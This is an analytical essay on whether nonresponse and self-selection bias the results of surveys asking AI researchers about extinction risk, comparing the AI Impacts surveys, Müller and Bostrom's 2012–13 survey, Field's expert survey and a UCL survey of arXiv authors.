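The share of respondents who gave at least a 5% chance fell with experience, from 54.4% among those with five or more years in their field to 51.4% among those with ten or more and 48.0% among those with twenty or more. So the claim that half of researchers see at least a 5% chance did not hold for the most experienced group. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect, and the most experienced group may have been small. But if veterans answered less often than newcomers, the survey overstated concern. The team collected PhD start years for both samples but did not report participation by start year.

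The survey probably understated concern because people in Asia were underrepresented. In the team's regional breakdown of timing forecasts, about 39% of respondents had studied in Asia as undergraduates. If such people were 84% as likely as average to respond, they made up about 46% of those invited. If the share concerned was 10 points higher among them than among everyone else, correcting the 7-point shortfall would raise the overall share by 0.7 points. Grace points out that critics worry about a bias in the opposite direction.

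Together, these corrections would probably move the result by a point or two, and some of them would cancel out.

### Why similar demographics don't show similar opinions

Suppose that 25% of the people in every demographic group are concerned, and that they are twice as likely to answer as the rest. Respondents would then match nonrespondents on gender, region, seniority and employer, but 40% of respondents would be concerned.

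A demographic comparison can reveal bias in opinions only to the extent that demographics predict opinions. In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that most of the traits they measured had no statistically significant association with answers about high-level machine intelligence. If employer and opinion are unrelated, the absence of some industry researchers does little harm, but even a perfect balance between industry and academia would have been almost no evidence of a balance between worried and unworried people.

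Grace and colleagues compared 406 respondents to the 2016 survey with 399 nonrespondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. They concluded that they could rule out a large bias from these traits, but not from traits they hadn't measured.

### Could people tell that the survey was about risk?

Grace first argues that the vague invitation limited self-selection by opinion, because researchers concerned about extinction can't seek out a survey on that subject if they don't know what the survey is about.

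Some recipients could have known beforehand that the survey asked about extinction. In an FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace acknowledges the links to earlier rounds but says that the linked pages did not foreground extinction, and that the page on the 2022 survey "doesn't get to it for a while". But the second point in that page's summary of results is the 5% median for outcomes such as human extinction. The page also lists press coverage, including a New York Times article titled "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us". Few recipients may have followed the link, but anyone who had read such an article could have recognised the survey without it. Grace and colleagues accept that this had become "increasingly likely" by 2023.

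Grace replies that recognition of AI Impacts should vary between groups. People educated in the United States would presumably be more likely to know of it than people educated in Asia, yet the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was at least 5% in every group the team checked. The 2016 results are better evidence. AI Impacts was almost unknown then, and the median and mean were the same as in 2023. If its later fame had drawn in many more worried researchers, both figures should have risen, unless real concern had fallen by a similar amount. The comparison can't detect a bias that already existed in 2016.

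People could also discover the subject after opening the questionnaire, because they could view the first three pages without answering anything and the third page mentions human extinction. Grace thinks that many of the 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing left before the third page, and that any resulting bias is small.

The 492 people who opened the survey but left could affect the claim that at least half of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance or more. If all 492 would have given it less than 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to 49%, and the share giving at least 10% would fall from 38% to 32%. It is very unlikely that all of them were unconcerned, but some people do leave because of what they read, as Thomas Dietterich did. The calculation also leaves out the roughly 15,000 people at working addresses who never opened the survey.

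### Did unconcerned people drop out partway?

In 2023, about 95% of respondents reached the last question, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace argues that if many researchers were refusing the survey because they disliked questions about extinction, others should have quit when they reached those questions, but hardly anyone did.

That inference is weaker because people who have already spent time answering several pages of a questionnaire that pays $50 have a reason to continue that someone who dislikes the topic from the start does not. The 95% figure also doesn't count the 492 people who left before answering as dropouts.

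The defence also doesn't apply to the 2022 survey, which only 536 of the 738 respondents finished. The question on long-run impact was answered by 559 people, 48% of whom gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If none of the other 179 would have done so, the share among all 738 would have been 36%, close to the 38% recorded a year later. Dropouts could therefore account for the whole apparent fall in concern between the two surveys.

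The answers to the direct extinction questions are evidence against this explanation. These questions came near the end, where dropout should have skewed the results most, but their mean answers barely changed between 2022 and 2023. But they got only 149 and 162 answers in 2022, so a difference of three or four points could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Were the respondents unusually interested in the subject?

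ESPAI asks how much thought people have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", for which the questionnaire gives the example "This has been a particular interest of mine". Grace treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work professionally on reducing existential risk from AI. Grace concedes that these people were probably more likely to take part. A handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation.

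The arithmetic supports Grace. If every one of the 10.3% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, removing them all would lower the share of respondents giving at least 10% from 38% to 31%, and the share giving at least 5% from 57.8% to 53%. Even this excessive correction would leave the median at 5%.

A critic can reply that people below the top of the scale are interested in the topic too. The next category is "a lot", meaning that the person has thought enough to have views on the topic. In the paper's appendix, 1,113 people are in the two highest categories, about 41% of those who answered the long-run question. Their effect on the results depends on how their opinions differ from everyone else's, and the appendix is inconsistent about that difference.

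| | "Very little" or "a little" thought (621 people) | "A lot" or "a great deal" (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave "extremely good" more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Gave "extremely bad" more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for "extremely good" | 10% | 15% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |

The top two rows come from one of the paper's tables and the bottom two from another. If 71% of a group give a probability above 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, so it can't be 5%. If only 41% of the group went above 10% for an extremely good outcome, the median for that outcome can't be 15%. The January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues has the same figures, so the journal did not introduce the conflict when preparing the article.

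The overall totals make the 71% figure hard to believe. It would mean that about 1,000 people in these two groups put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, but only about 1,025 people in the whole survey put it at 10% or more. That would leave just 20 or 30 such people among the roughly 900 respondents who had given the subject "a moderate amount" of thought.

Most likely, someone swapped the two percentages in the right-hand column. If 71% belongs to the extremely good outcome and 41% to the extremely bad one, both medians for that group make sense. The swap also fits the totals, which would put the share of the moderate group giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome at about 37%, between the 34% and 41% of the groups on either side. It doesn't explain why 68% of the people who had thought little reportedly gave an extremely good outcome more than 10% when their median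 was exactly 10%. That mismatch disappears if "more than 10%" means "at least 10%", and Grace and colleagues use the two phrases interchangeably elsewhere in the paper.

This reconstruction is inferred from published totals. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey, but its subject was forecasts of when AI would reach various milestones. The anonymised answers are public, so a single cross-tabulation would show whether the swap happened, but the 71% is not safe to cite until someone publishes one.

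The estimated bias depends on which figure is right. Suppose people in the top two categories were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. If 41% of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, correcting for their overrepresentation would lower the overall share from 38% to about 37%. If 71% of them did, the correction would lower it to about 30%.

People who had thought more about the risk seemed somewhat more worried on the direct extinction questions, with a median answer of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought less. Grace and colleagues say it is unclear whether thinking about the risk leads people to worry or the reverse.

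### What the uninterested respondents can show

Grace's best argument is based on the respondents who reported having thought little about the subject, and had at most discussed it a few times. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. People who have barely considered a risk are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because they fear it.

Because so many respondents answered exactly 5%, an unchanged median is weak evidence. The share of this group who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10% is more informative. It was 34%, not far below the 38% of all respondents who gave at least 10%, and it doesn't depend on the doubtful column in the appendix. So enthusiasts for AI safety can't have produced most of the reported concern.

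Although the test would show whether too many worried enthusiasts answered, it can't show whether too few well-informed sceptics did. Researchers who refuse the survey because talk of extinction seems misguided have usually thought about the subject a good deal, so their absence won't show up among respondents who have hardly considered it.

Grace has a little evidence on refusals of this kind. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take the survey a link for explaining why. Tens of thousands of people could have used the link, but only 12 did. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI down and attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

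From this, Grace suggests that something like 10% of nonrespondents might decline because of their opinions, but doubts the figure is that high and says the effect would be small anyway. If all of those people were unconcerned and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the 2023 share giving at least 10% would fall from 38% to 35%, and the share giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to 53%. If the proportion were instead two in twelve, the raw figure, the latter share would fall to just under 50%. Two in twelve is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to nearly half, and the twelve people who explained their refusal may not be typical of those who refused.

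### Logos and larger payments

In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, drawn from Oxford, AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford centre that studied existential risks) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, known for its warnings about AI). Some invitations had no logo. All the combinations of logos produced response rates of 8–9% before the later reminders. Response rates varied more by affiliation, but the pattern looked like noise, with Oxford alone doing especially well and Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute especially badly.

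Grace calls this "not a careful scientific experiment". The team wanted to raise the response rate, so it sent invitations in tiny successive batches, changed other parts of the invitation along the way, and concentrated on whatever seemed promising. Even a careful experiment could have missed a skew in the answers if it measured only the response rate, because a MIRI logo could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics. To test for that, the team would need to compare the answers given under each logo.

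A critic on a forum proposed inviting a smaller random sample, perhaps 4,000 people, and paying each of them much more. Grace replied that AI Impacts had already tried $100 and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. The critic doubted that the rate had really fallen and asked whether the decrease was statistically significant, but thought a levelling-off was plausible. Neither a decrease nor a levelling-off would show whether the people who ignored the offer had different opinions from those who answered.

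A payment that does raise the response rate is more useful, because it brings in people who would otherwise not have answered. If their answers match those of people who respond for less money, opinions probably have little effect on who responds, at least among people whom money can persuade. Grace lists such an experiment, with some people receiving much more than $50, among the things AI Impacts could still do.

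The 2023 pilot allows a small test of whether nonresponse skewed the answers. For four days, one randomly chosen group had an offer of $50 and the other had none. With 1,003 invitations in each group, comparing their answers would detect only a large difference in opinion. Grace and colleagues report that the offer substantially raised the response rate, but not whether the paid group was less worried about AI.

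## Who agrees to answer questions about extinction, and who refuses?

Survey methodologists have run experiments on topics other than AI in which they knew beforehand who was likely to be interested. Those experiments give a rough idea of how much more likely concerned researchers might be than others to answer a survey about AI risk.

### How people decide whether to take part

Groves, Singer and Corning (2000), in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation*, proposed that people react differently to the same features of a survey. One person cares about the topic, another about the organisation running the survey, and a third about the payment. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) explains that *leverage* is how much a feature matters to a person and whether it attracts or repels them, and *salience* is how prominent the feature is when the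 person decides whether to take part. A feature that someone cares about has no influence if the invitation doesn't mention it.

Suppose three AI researchers are invited to take a survey. For each, a payment is worth +3 points and the effort of answering −2. The topic of extinction is worth +3 to the researcher who worries about it, 0 to the indifferent one and −3 to the sceptic who finds the question silly. Each adds up the points that apply and answers if the total is above zero.

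| Invitation | Worried | Indifferent | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the topic, no payment | +1, answers | −2 | −5 |
| Names the topic, offers payment | +4, answers | +1, answers | −2 |
| Omits the topic, offers payment | +1, answers | +1, answers | +1, answers |
| Omits the topic, no payment | −2 | −2 | −2 |

In this invented example, paying people adds only the indifferent researcher to the respondents, while not mentioning the topic adds the sceptic as well. A different sceptic, who has spent years arguing against extinction scenarios, might give the topic +3 and answer as readily as the worried researcher. The theory predicts that interested people will answer more often, which raises reported concern only if they are more worried than the rest.

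The reasons people give are consistent with this. Singer's *Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation* (2011) describes a telephone survey in which interviewers asked people whether they would take part in a hypothetical survey, and why. Willing people mentioned the payment, interest in the topic, helping the research or wanting their opinions heard. Unwilling people mentioned privacy, lack of interest or lack of time. But everyone in the study had already agreed to one telephone survey, so it did not include people who refuse all such surveys.

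### How much does interest in the topic matter?

Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004), in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, sampled five populations with known attributes related to the topics of five surveys, which gave them some evidence of each person's interest before anyone answered. They also varied the incentive to test whether money narrows the gap in participation between interested and uninterested people.

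The odds of cooperating were roughly 40% higher when the topic was likely to interest the person. The researchers suspected that the effect could be much larger if the introduction gave the topic more prominence. They measured the effect when people first heard the introduction. The effect on the overall response rate was smaller because some people never heard it.

A 40% increase in the odds of answering raises the probability of answering by less than 40%. If half of uninterested people answer, 40% higher odds means that 58% of interested people do, making them 1.17 times as likely to answer. If only 13.5% of uninterested people answer, about 18% of interested people do, making them 1.33 times as likely. The second case is closer to ESPAI's response rate.

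In the earlier example, 40% of survey respondents are concerned. A ratio of 1.33 would cause the largest error if every concerned researcher were interested in the topic and no unconcerned researcher were, and the true share would then be about 33%. If, more plausibly, 60% of concerned researchers and 30% of the others are interested, concerned people are only 1.09 times as likely to answer, and the true share is about 38%. Even if interest and concern matched perfectly, Christiano's starting guess of 1.5 would require interest to raise the odds of answering by about 60%.

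These figures are only a guide to email surveys, because deleting an email is easier than refusing a person. Keusch's *The role of topic interest and topic salience* cites a 1997 study in which interest in the topic named in the subject line strongly influenced whether people opened the message. Interest could easily matter more than Groves, Presser and Dipko found if the email is headed "Will AI kill everyone?", and would probably matter less if it is about "the future of AI progress".

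The National Research Council cites the 2004 study as showing that when the topic affects people's decision to take part, refusals cause error on questions related to that topic. But in *Experiments in Producing Nonresponse Bias* (2006), Groves, Couper and colleagues tried to create such errors by varying the stated topic, the sponsor and the incentive, and their results were mixed. So a survey with an attractive topic will not necessarily have a large bias, even on questions about that topic.

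*Science and survey management* cites *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* for the idea that larger incentives may recruit people who don't care about a survey's topic. If that holds for AI researchers, ESPAI's $50 payment should have made its sample less dependent on interest in AI's future than an unpaid survey's sample would be.

### Which way does each motive push the results?

People may answer or refuse a survey about AI risk for several reasons, some of which raise reported concern while others lower it.

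| Motive | Effect on reported concern | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned people answer because the subject matters to them | Raises it | Measured for interest in other topics, but not for concern about AI |
| Sceptics refuse because they reject the question | Raises it | Individual refusals, but no reliable rate |
| Sceptics answer to correct the record | Lowers it | People say they answer surveys to be heard, but there is no count of sceptics who do so |
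| Sceptics refuse because they distrust a sponsor known for warning about AI | Raises it | A known reason for refusing surveys in general, not measured separately here |
| Scientists in other fields feel unqualified | Unknown | Not measured |
| Busy people ignore the email | None, unless busy people have different opinions | Individual cases and ESPAI's comparison of citation counts |

Some evidence, including from ESPAI, suggests that people interested in AI risk are more worried about it than others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Those more familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals such as self-preservation, tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, so many experts did not fit this pattern.

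Scientists outside AI are harder to predict. A geologist may assume that a questionnaire about machine intelligence is meant for someone else. In a large US health survey in 2008, interviewers recorded "survey content does not apply" among the reasons for refusing. The absence of geologists who feel unqualified raises the reported median if they would have entered 0%, but barely changes it if they would have repeated the 5% they had read about in the news. Asking respondents how expert they feel doesn't show which is the case, because people who stayed away for lack of expertise never see the question.

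### What is known about people who refused?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, gave a keynote at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016) later invited the participants to answer the questionnaire reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs and what would follow. Dreyfus refused, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided.

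Müller and Bostrom had worried about this kind of refusal. They avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which people associate with particular camps. In their letter to highly cited AI authors, they asked for answers "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But they also said in the letter that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. That title could have put off sceptics who might have accepted the neutral wording.

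Some sceptics did answer. Of the 170 respondents, 28 chose "never" for the year by which such machines would be 90% likely to exist, and about 30 said that no method would ever contribute to building them. Respondents could express disbelief when asked about arrival dates, but they were all told to assume that the machines would exist when asked about the impact on humanity.

Thomas Dietterich objected to the same kind of assumption in ESPAI. He told Scientific American that almost any answer to such questions could be used to support alarming conclusions. He liked some of the other questions, but he would have preferred a careful analysis of each risk rather than a poll about how much to worry.

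Another critic in the article, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey but later regretted it because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face and also a critic in the article, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She guessed that the people who do answer are more junior and get less email or are keener to be heard.

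A journalist chose these three because they had criticisms, so their cases can't show how often critics refuse, only that critics sometimes don't respond for reasons other than protest. If researchers who worry about extinction ignore unsolicited email as often as Mitchell does, that habit doesn't bias the results.

Dreyfus and Dietterich also did not say what probability of catastrophe they would have entered. Dreyfus's answer would presumably have been very low, but Dietterich's criticism of the questions is compatible with a 1% or 5% chance of extinction. Counting every methodological objection as an answer of zero would overstate the bias.

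### Müller and Bostrom's 28 nonrespondents

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Two of the groups had attended conferences that Müller, or he and Bostrom together, had organised or hosted. The other two were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most cited living authors in AI, most of whom probably didn't know Müller or Bostrom.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
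|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | About 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| Most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% |

The group with the highest response rate gave the highest probability of catastrophe, and the group with the lowest response rate gave the lowest. People from the general intelligence conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered. Weighting each group by its share of invitations lowers the overall mean from 18% to about 12%. This corrects only for differences in response rates between groups. The 12% still describes an arbitrary mixture of groups, nearly half of it Greek, rather than AI researchers in general.

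Even that correction assumes that nonrespondents had the same opinions as members of their group who answered. To check this, Müller and Bostrom randomly chose 11 nonrespondents from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors. They wrote to each personally, pressed them to respond and explained that an answer would help the researchers understand bias. One person from the conference and two of the most cited authors replied.

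The person from the conference expected the machines earlier than the group's mean date but later than its median. The two highly cited authors expected them earlier than both their group's mean and its median. On average, these two gave a 50% chance that the machines would arrive by about 2025, some 25 years before their group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that nonrespondents would have given later dates, but said the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

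Three answers are too few to support even a weak conclusion about risk. If 63% of the nonrespondents were worried about catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance that all three people would say they were unworried.

Even if all 28 people had replied, the margin of error for an evenly split opinion would have been up to 18 points either way. But 25 of them ignored a personal appeal as well as the original invitation and its reminders. Those who respond to such an appeal may have been busy or forgetful the first time, but people who reject the whole exercise, as Dreyfus did, are the most likely to refuse again, and their answers are the ones that would reveal the suspected bias.

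Müller and Bostrom also reported the comparison only for arrival dates. People who expect powerful machines at the same time can disagree about how dangerous they will be, so similar dates wouldn't show similar levels of concern. The follow-up also didn't include the Greek association, where 90% of members hadn't answered. Müller and Bostrom had reached its members through a mailing list and couldn't tell who had responded. They left out the general intelligence group because they thought it was already biased in the opposite direction.

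### Field's survey of 111 experts

Severin Field ran his survey during a fellowship at ERA, an AI safety programme in Cambridge. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and estimated a response rate of 10%. He also wrote to around 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections and people who had taken part in the fellowship. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship.

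Field told people in the consent form that the survey would assess their familiarity with "AI and AI safety concepts" and that they would read an excerpt about an AI threat. In leverage-salience terms, this made the topic salient to anyone who opened the survey. He acknowledges that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond, and sceptics less likely.

His most quoted result is that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample. Even if they all agreed, removing them would lower the figure only to about 75%, so recruiting safety researchers through the fellowship had little effect on this result. The academics, who made up two-thirds of the sample, could be a larger source of error if those who cared about safety were more likely to answer.

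Field suggests that separating academics, industry researchers and safety researchers may reduce the selection bias. Separating the groups does stop the safety researchers from raising the academics' average, but it can't correct for selection among the academics.

The respondents don't seem to have been mainly enthusiasts, as 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Plenty of sceptics evidently took part despite the stated topic, since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 42% that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. But nobody can say whether 43% is too low without knowing how common these opinions are among the people who didn't answer. The sample is also small enough for chance alone to move that figure by about 10 points.

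### Should the invitation mention extinction?

Leaving extinction out of the invitation limits self-selection, at least among people who don't recognise the survey team. It also raises an ethical problem, because participants should have a fair idea of what they are agreeing to. Someone who objects to extinction questions might reasonably feel misled on finding them halfway through.

Telling people in advance that a survey asks about extinction may reduce response rates less than survey teams fear. Singer describes a national experiment, published in 1978, in which interviewers told only some people about the survey's sensitive content. This made no significant difference to the response rate, whereas asking for a signature lowered it by about 7 points. But the sensitive content in such a study is personal, and a scientist who rejects a question about extinction isn't protecting a secret.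 As with the logos on ESPAI's invitations, the response rate could also stay the same while the mix of people who answer changes.

Too much reassurance can put people off. In later experiments, Singer and colleagues paired a harmless topic with an elaborate promise of confidentiality. Students who read it were more likely to expect threatening or personal questions, and people were less willing to take part than when they got a short promise or none. A long warning about disturbing content might also make an AI survey seem more alarming than it is. A plain sentence saying that the questions cover possible benefits and serious harms, including extinction, would tell people what they need to know.

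Hiding the topic in the invitation may only delay some of the self-selection. According to *Dropouts on the Web*, people's reasons for starting a survey compete with growing fatigue and boredom as it continues. Interest in the topic can help them persist. *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* (2026) cites evidence that people interested in politics are less likely to drop out of political panels. A survey with a vague invitation could therefore recruit a balanced group of researchers but lose more of the uninterested ones before they reach the extinction questions.

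In Field's survey, only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final third, which came after the reading passage. The others may have disliked the subject or not wanted to spend up to five minutes reading, and the figures can't be used to separate the two explanations. ESPAI, which sent a vague invitation and offered payment, lost a much smaller share of its respondents partway.

Unlike early refusal, late dropout is visible to the survey team. Suppose 100 people start a survey, five leave when they reach the extinction question and the rest answer it. The missing answers can change the share of concerned people among the 100 by at most 5 percentage points. The team can also compare the five people's earlier answers, such as their forecasts of AI progress, with those of the people who stayed. If the same five had refused on reading the invitation, the team could not have distinguished them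 from the hundreds of people who never opened the email.

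## Why do surveys of AI researchers disagree?

In 2023, the median respondent to ESPAI gave a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The following summer, only 3% of respondents to the University College London (UCL) survey named existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them about AI. Karanam, who did most of the categorising of the answers, called the results a corrective to media hype about extinction.

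The two teams recruited different people and asked them different questions, so either could explain the gap.

| | Open question: share naming existential risk | Probability question: median |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv authors, unpaid (UCL) | 3.4% | Not asked |
| Authors at six venues, offered $50 (ESPAI) | Not asked | 5% |

Comparing two numbers in the same row would show the effect of the question, and comparing two in the same column would show the effect of who answered. Neither comparison is possible here because each row and column has only one number.

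### Three response rates from one survey

O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 arXiv authors in June 2024, sent two reminders and closed the survey after a month. The response rate is 7.6% counting the questionnaires people started, 5.3% counting those they completed and 4.3% counting those the team analysed.

O'Donovan and colleagues quote the highest figure and describe it as in line with the 8% that Bao and colleagues got from AI scientists. AI Impacts quotes the lowest figure alongside ESPAI's 15%. Part of the difference arises because AI Impacts kept partial questionnaires and the UCL team discarded them.

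AI Impacts also objects that O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL excluded 1,058 of their completed questionnaires, or 20%. The team says it kept only people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. Survey software can record someone who clicks "no" as having finished, because that answer ends the questionnaire. If that happened here, the excluded people never saw the questions and there were no answers to analyse. If they did answer, including them would have put the share naming existential risk between 2.6% and 25%, reaching 25% only if all of them had named it.

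The 2,277 people who started but didn't finish are a larger group. The question about worries came early, judging by its number in the questionnaire, so many of them may have answered it before leaving. Those answers would show whether their worries differed from those of people who finished.

### How 3% and 5% can both be right

The 100 invented researchers, whose median probability of extinction was 5%, might also each be asked to name their greatest worry. A researcher who says 5% may well choose misinformation, which is already happening, over a catastrophe they think will probably never happen. If three of the ten researchers who said 80% name extinction and nobody else does, the team will report that 3% of researchers worry most about extinction.

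The same 100 people could also produce a very different answer to the open question. If everyone whose estimate was 5% or above named extinction because nothing else would be as bad, the share naming it would be 65%, and the median estimate would still be 5%. The open question measures what people think of first, and almost any result is compatible with the same probability estimates.

UCL's other results are just as compatible with ESPAI's. 87% of researchers said that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks or that the two are balanced, and 9% said that the risks are greater. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and otherwise expects AI to cure diseases could be among the 87%.

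The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. One researcher grouped a tenth of them into 65 categories, which the team reduced to 51 before coding the rest. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the scheme. Fears about advanced AI were spread over several categories: "existential risk" (3.4%), "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). ESPAI's extinction question includes disempowerment, so a closer match would be "existential risk" and "disempowerment" combined, at most 4.4%.

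All five categories add up to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. That could be above "malicious use", the largest single category at 10.6%. But merging categories raises the totals for other worries too, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Existential risk missed the top ten partly because the team divided the answers so finely, but misuse in its various forms was clearly the more common worry.

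O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. That inference is weaker because 51% of respondents to the same survey agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the team left undefined, is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. A person can expect AGI and still worry most about fraud or unemployment in the meantime.

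### Could different respondents explain the gap?

In the UCL survey, 3.4% of respondents named existential risk, while in ESPAI 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If we treat both answers as signs of the same concern, the gap between these shares shows how large a difference selection would have to explain.

Bias in ESPAI alone can't explain the difference if AI authors in general are like UCL's respondents. About 1,025 ESPAI respondents gave at least 10%, which is 5.6% of all the authors AI Impacts could reach. Even if every author who ignored the invitation would have given less than 10%, the true share would be higher than 3.4%.

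If bias in the UCL survey alone explained the disagreement, concerned researchers would have to be about one-seventeenth as likely as others to answer it. If both surveys were equally biased in opposite directions, concerned researchers would have to be about four times as likely as others to answer ESPAI and a quarter as likely to answer UCL's survey. The true share of concerned researchers would then be 13% in both surveyed groups. Christiano thought even a threefold effect was implausibly large, and this explanation needs a roughly fourfold effect in each survey.

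The sampling frames also differ. UCL's includes people who apply AI in other sciences or study it as social scientists, and they may be less concerned than NeurIPS authors. But the UCL results suggest that the mix of people matters less than the question. Among respondents who thought AGI inevitable, 5% expressed worries about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. So even if everyone in the sample had thought AGI inevitable, the figure on the open question would have been about 5%, well below 38%.

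Where researchers work could affect their answers in a way that neither survey would show. Karanam reports that the 3% was about the same in academia and industry, and ESPAI's medians for the two were equal. But "industry" combines the few companies training the most advanced models with thousands of firms that use AI for other purposes. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical that AI systems could improve themselves explosively. UCL's results mostly leave out researchers at frontier companies, since 77% of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

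The interviews can't be used to estimate percentages, because 25 people are too few and the researchers chose them for their prominence. But they are another example of how much the question affects the answers. The interviews were about the automation of AI research, and 20 of the 25 people identified it as one of the most severe and urgent risks. UCL's published list of worries has no category for it. Opinions may also have changed, since the interviews took place a year later, in August and September 2025.

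The format of a probability question can have an even larger effect. AI Impacts describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which one group of respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual format. AI Impacts adds that researchers have seen this only once and that it isn't clear which answers are more reliable. Even so, no plausible difference in who responds could produce an effect that large.

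### What each team says about the other

O'Donovan and colleagues object mainly to ESPAI's questions. They argue that asking researchers to forecast extinction treats them as having special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the organisation behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk.

The complaint about uncertainty is partly right. A headline median of 5% hides the disagreement between respondents who gave very high probabilities and those who gave probabilities near zero, but AI Impacts also publishes the distribution of answers, which shows it. ESPAI also covers risks other than extinction. Half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and the empowerment of authoritarian rulers before the survey first mentioned extinction. If the software chose that half at random, comparing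 the two halves' later answers would show whether mentioning extinction early makes people more worried about it.

Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but she argues that people have often assumed that nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and that even rough guesses are enough to disprove this. That argument depends much less on the sample than the claim about half of AI researchers does, because a few hundred concerned authors would be enough to support it. The UCL team also asked for a prediction, about whether "AGI is inevitable", but gave no date or definition.

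AI Impacts mainly criticizes how the UCL team found its respondents. Besides the low response rate and the excluded questionnaires, it says that the team reported no effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias and wasn't transparent about its choice of population. The March 2026 paper addresses the transparency criticism by giving the arXiv categories, the dates and the number of authors. The criticism about nonresponse still stands. O'Donovan and colleagues sent reminders and acknowledge that some self-selection is likely, but they don't compare respondents with the roughly 92,000 people who never started the survey. They could do so fairly easily, because arXiv lists every author's papers and subject categories.

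A suspicious recipient could see either team as biased. AI Impacts is associated with warnings about extinction. The UCL researchers work on responsible innovation, and the first report on their survey, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), presents it as part of a programme on public voices in AI. In a later paper, they urge policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". A researcher who finds talk of extinction silly might ignore AI Impacts and answer UCL, while one who finds social science tiresome might do the opposite, though nobody has measured either effect.

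### An experiment that would settle it

Teams that adapt ESPAI's question often change several things at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed a Harvard audience rather than ESPAI's respondents, added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, and replaced a typed number with a choice of ranges.

A better test would ask one sample of AI researchers both questions in random order. Half would first see UCL's open question about their greatest worry, and half would first see ESPAI's question about the probability of extinction. Because the split is random, the two groups should hold the same opinions on average, whatever biases affected who took the survey.

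If 3% of the first group named existential risk while the second group's median was 5%, the difference between the questions would explain the disagreement. If 15% of the first group named it, UCL's figure would be due in large part to who answered that survey, or to a change in opinion since 2024. With 1,000 people in each group, a share of about 3% would have a margin of error of about 1 percentage point.

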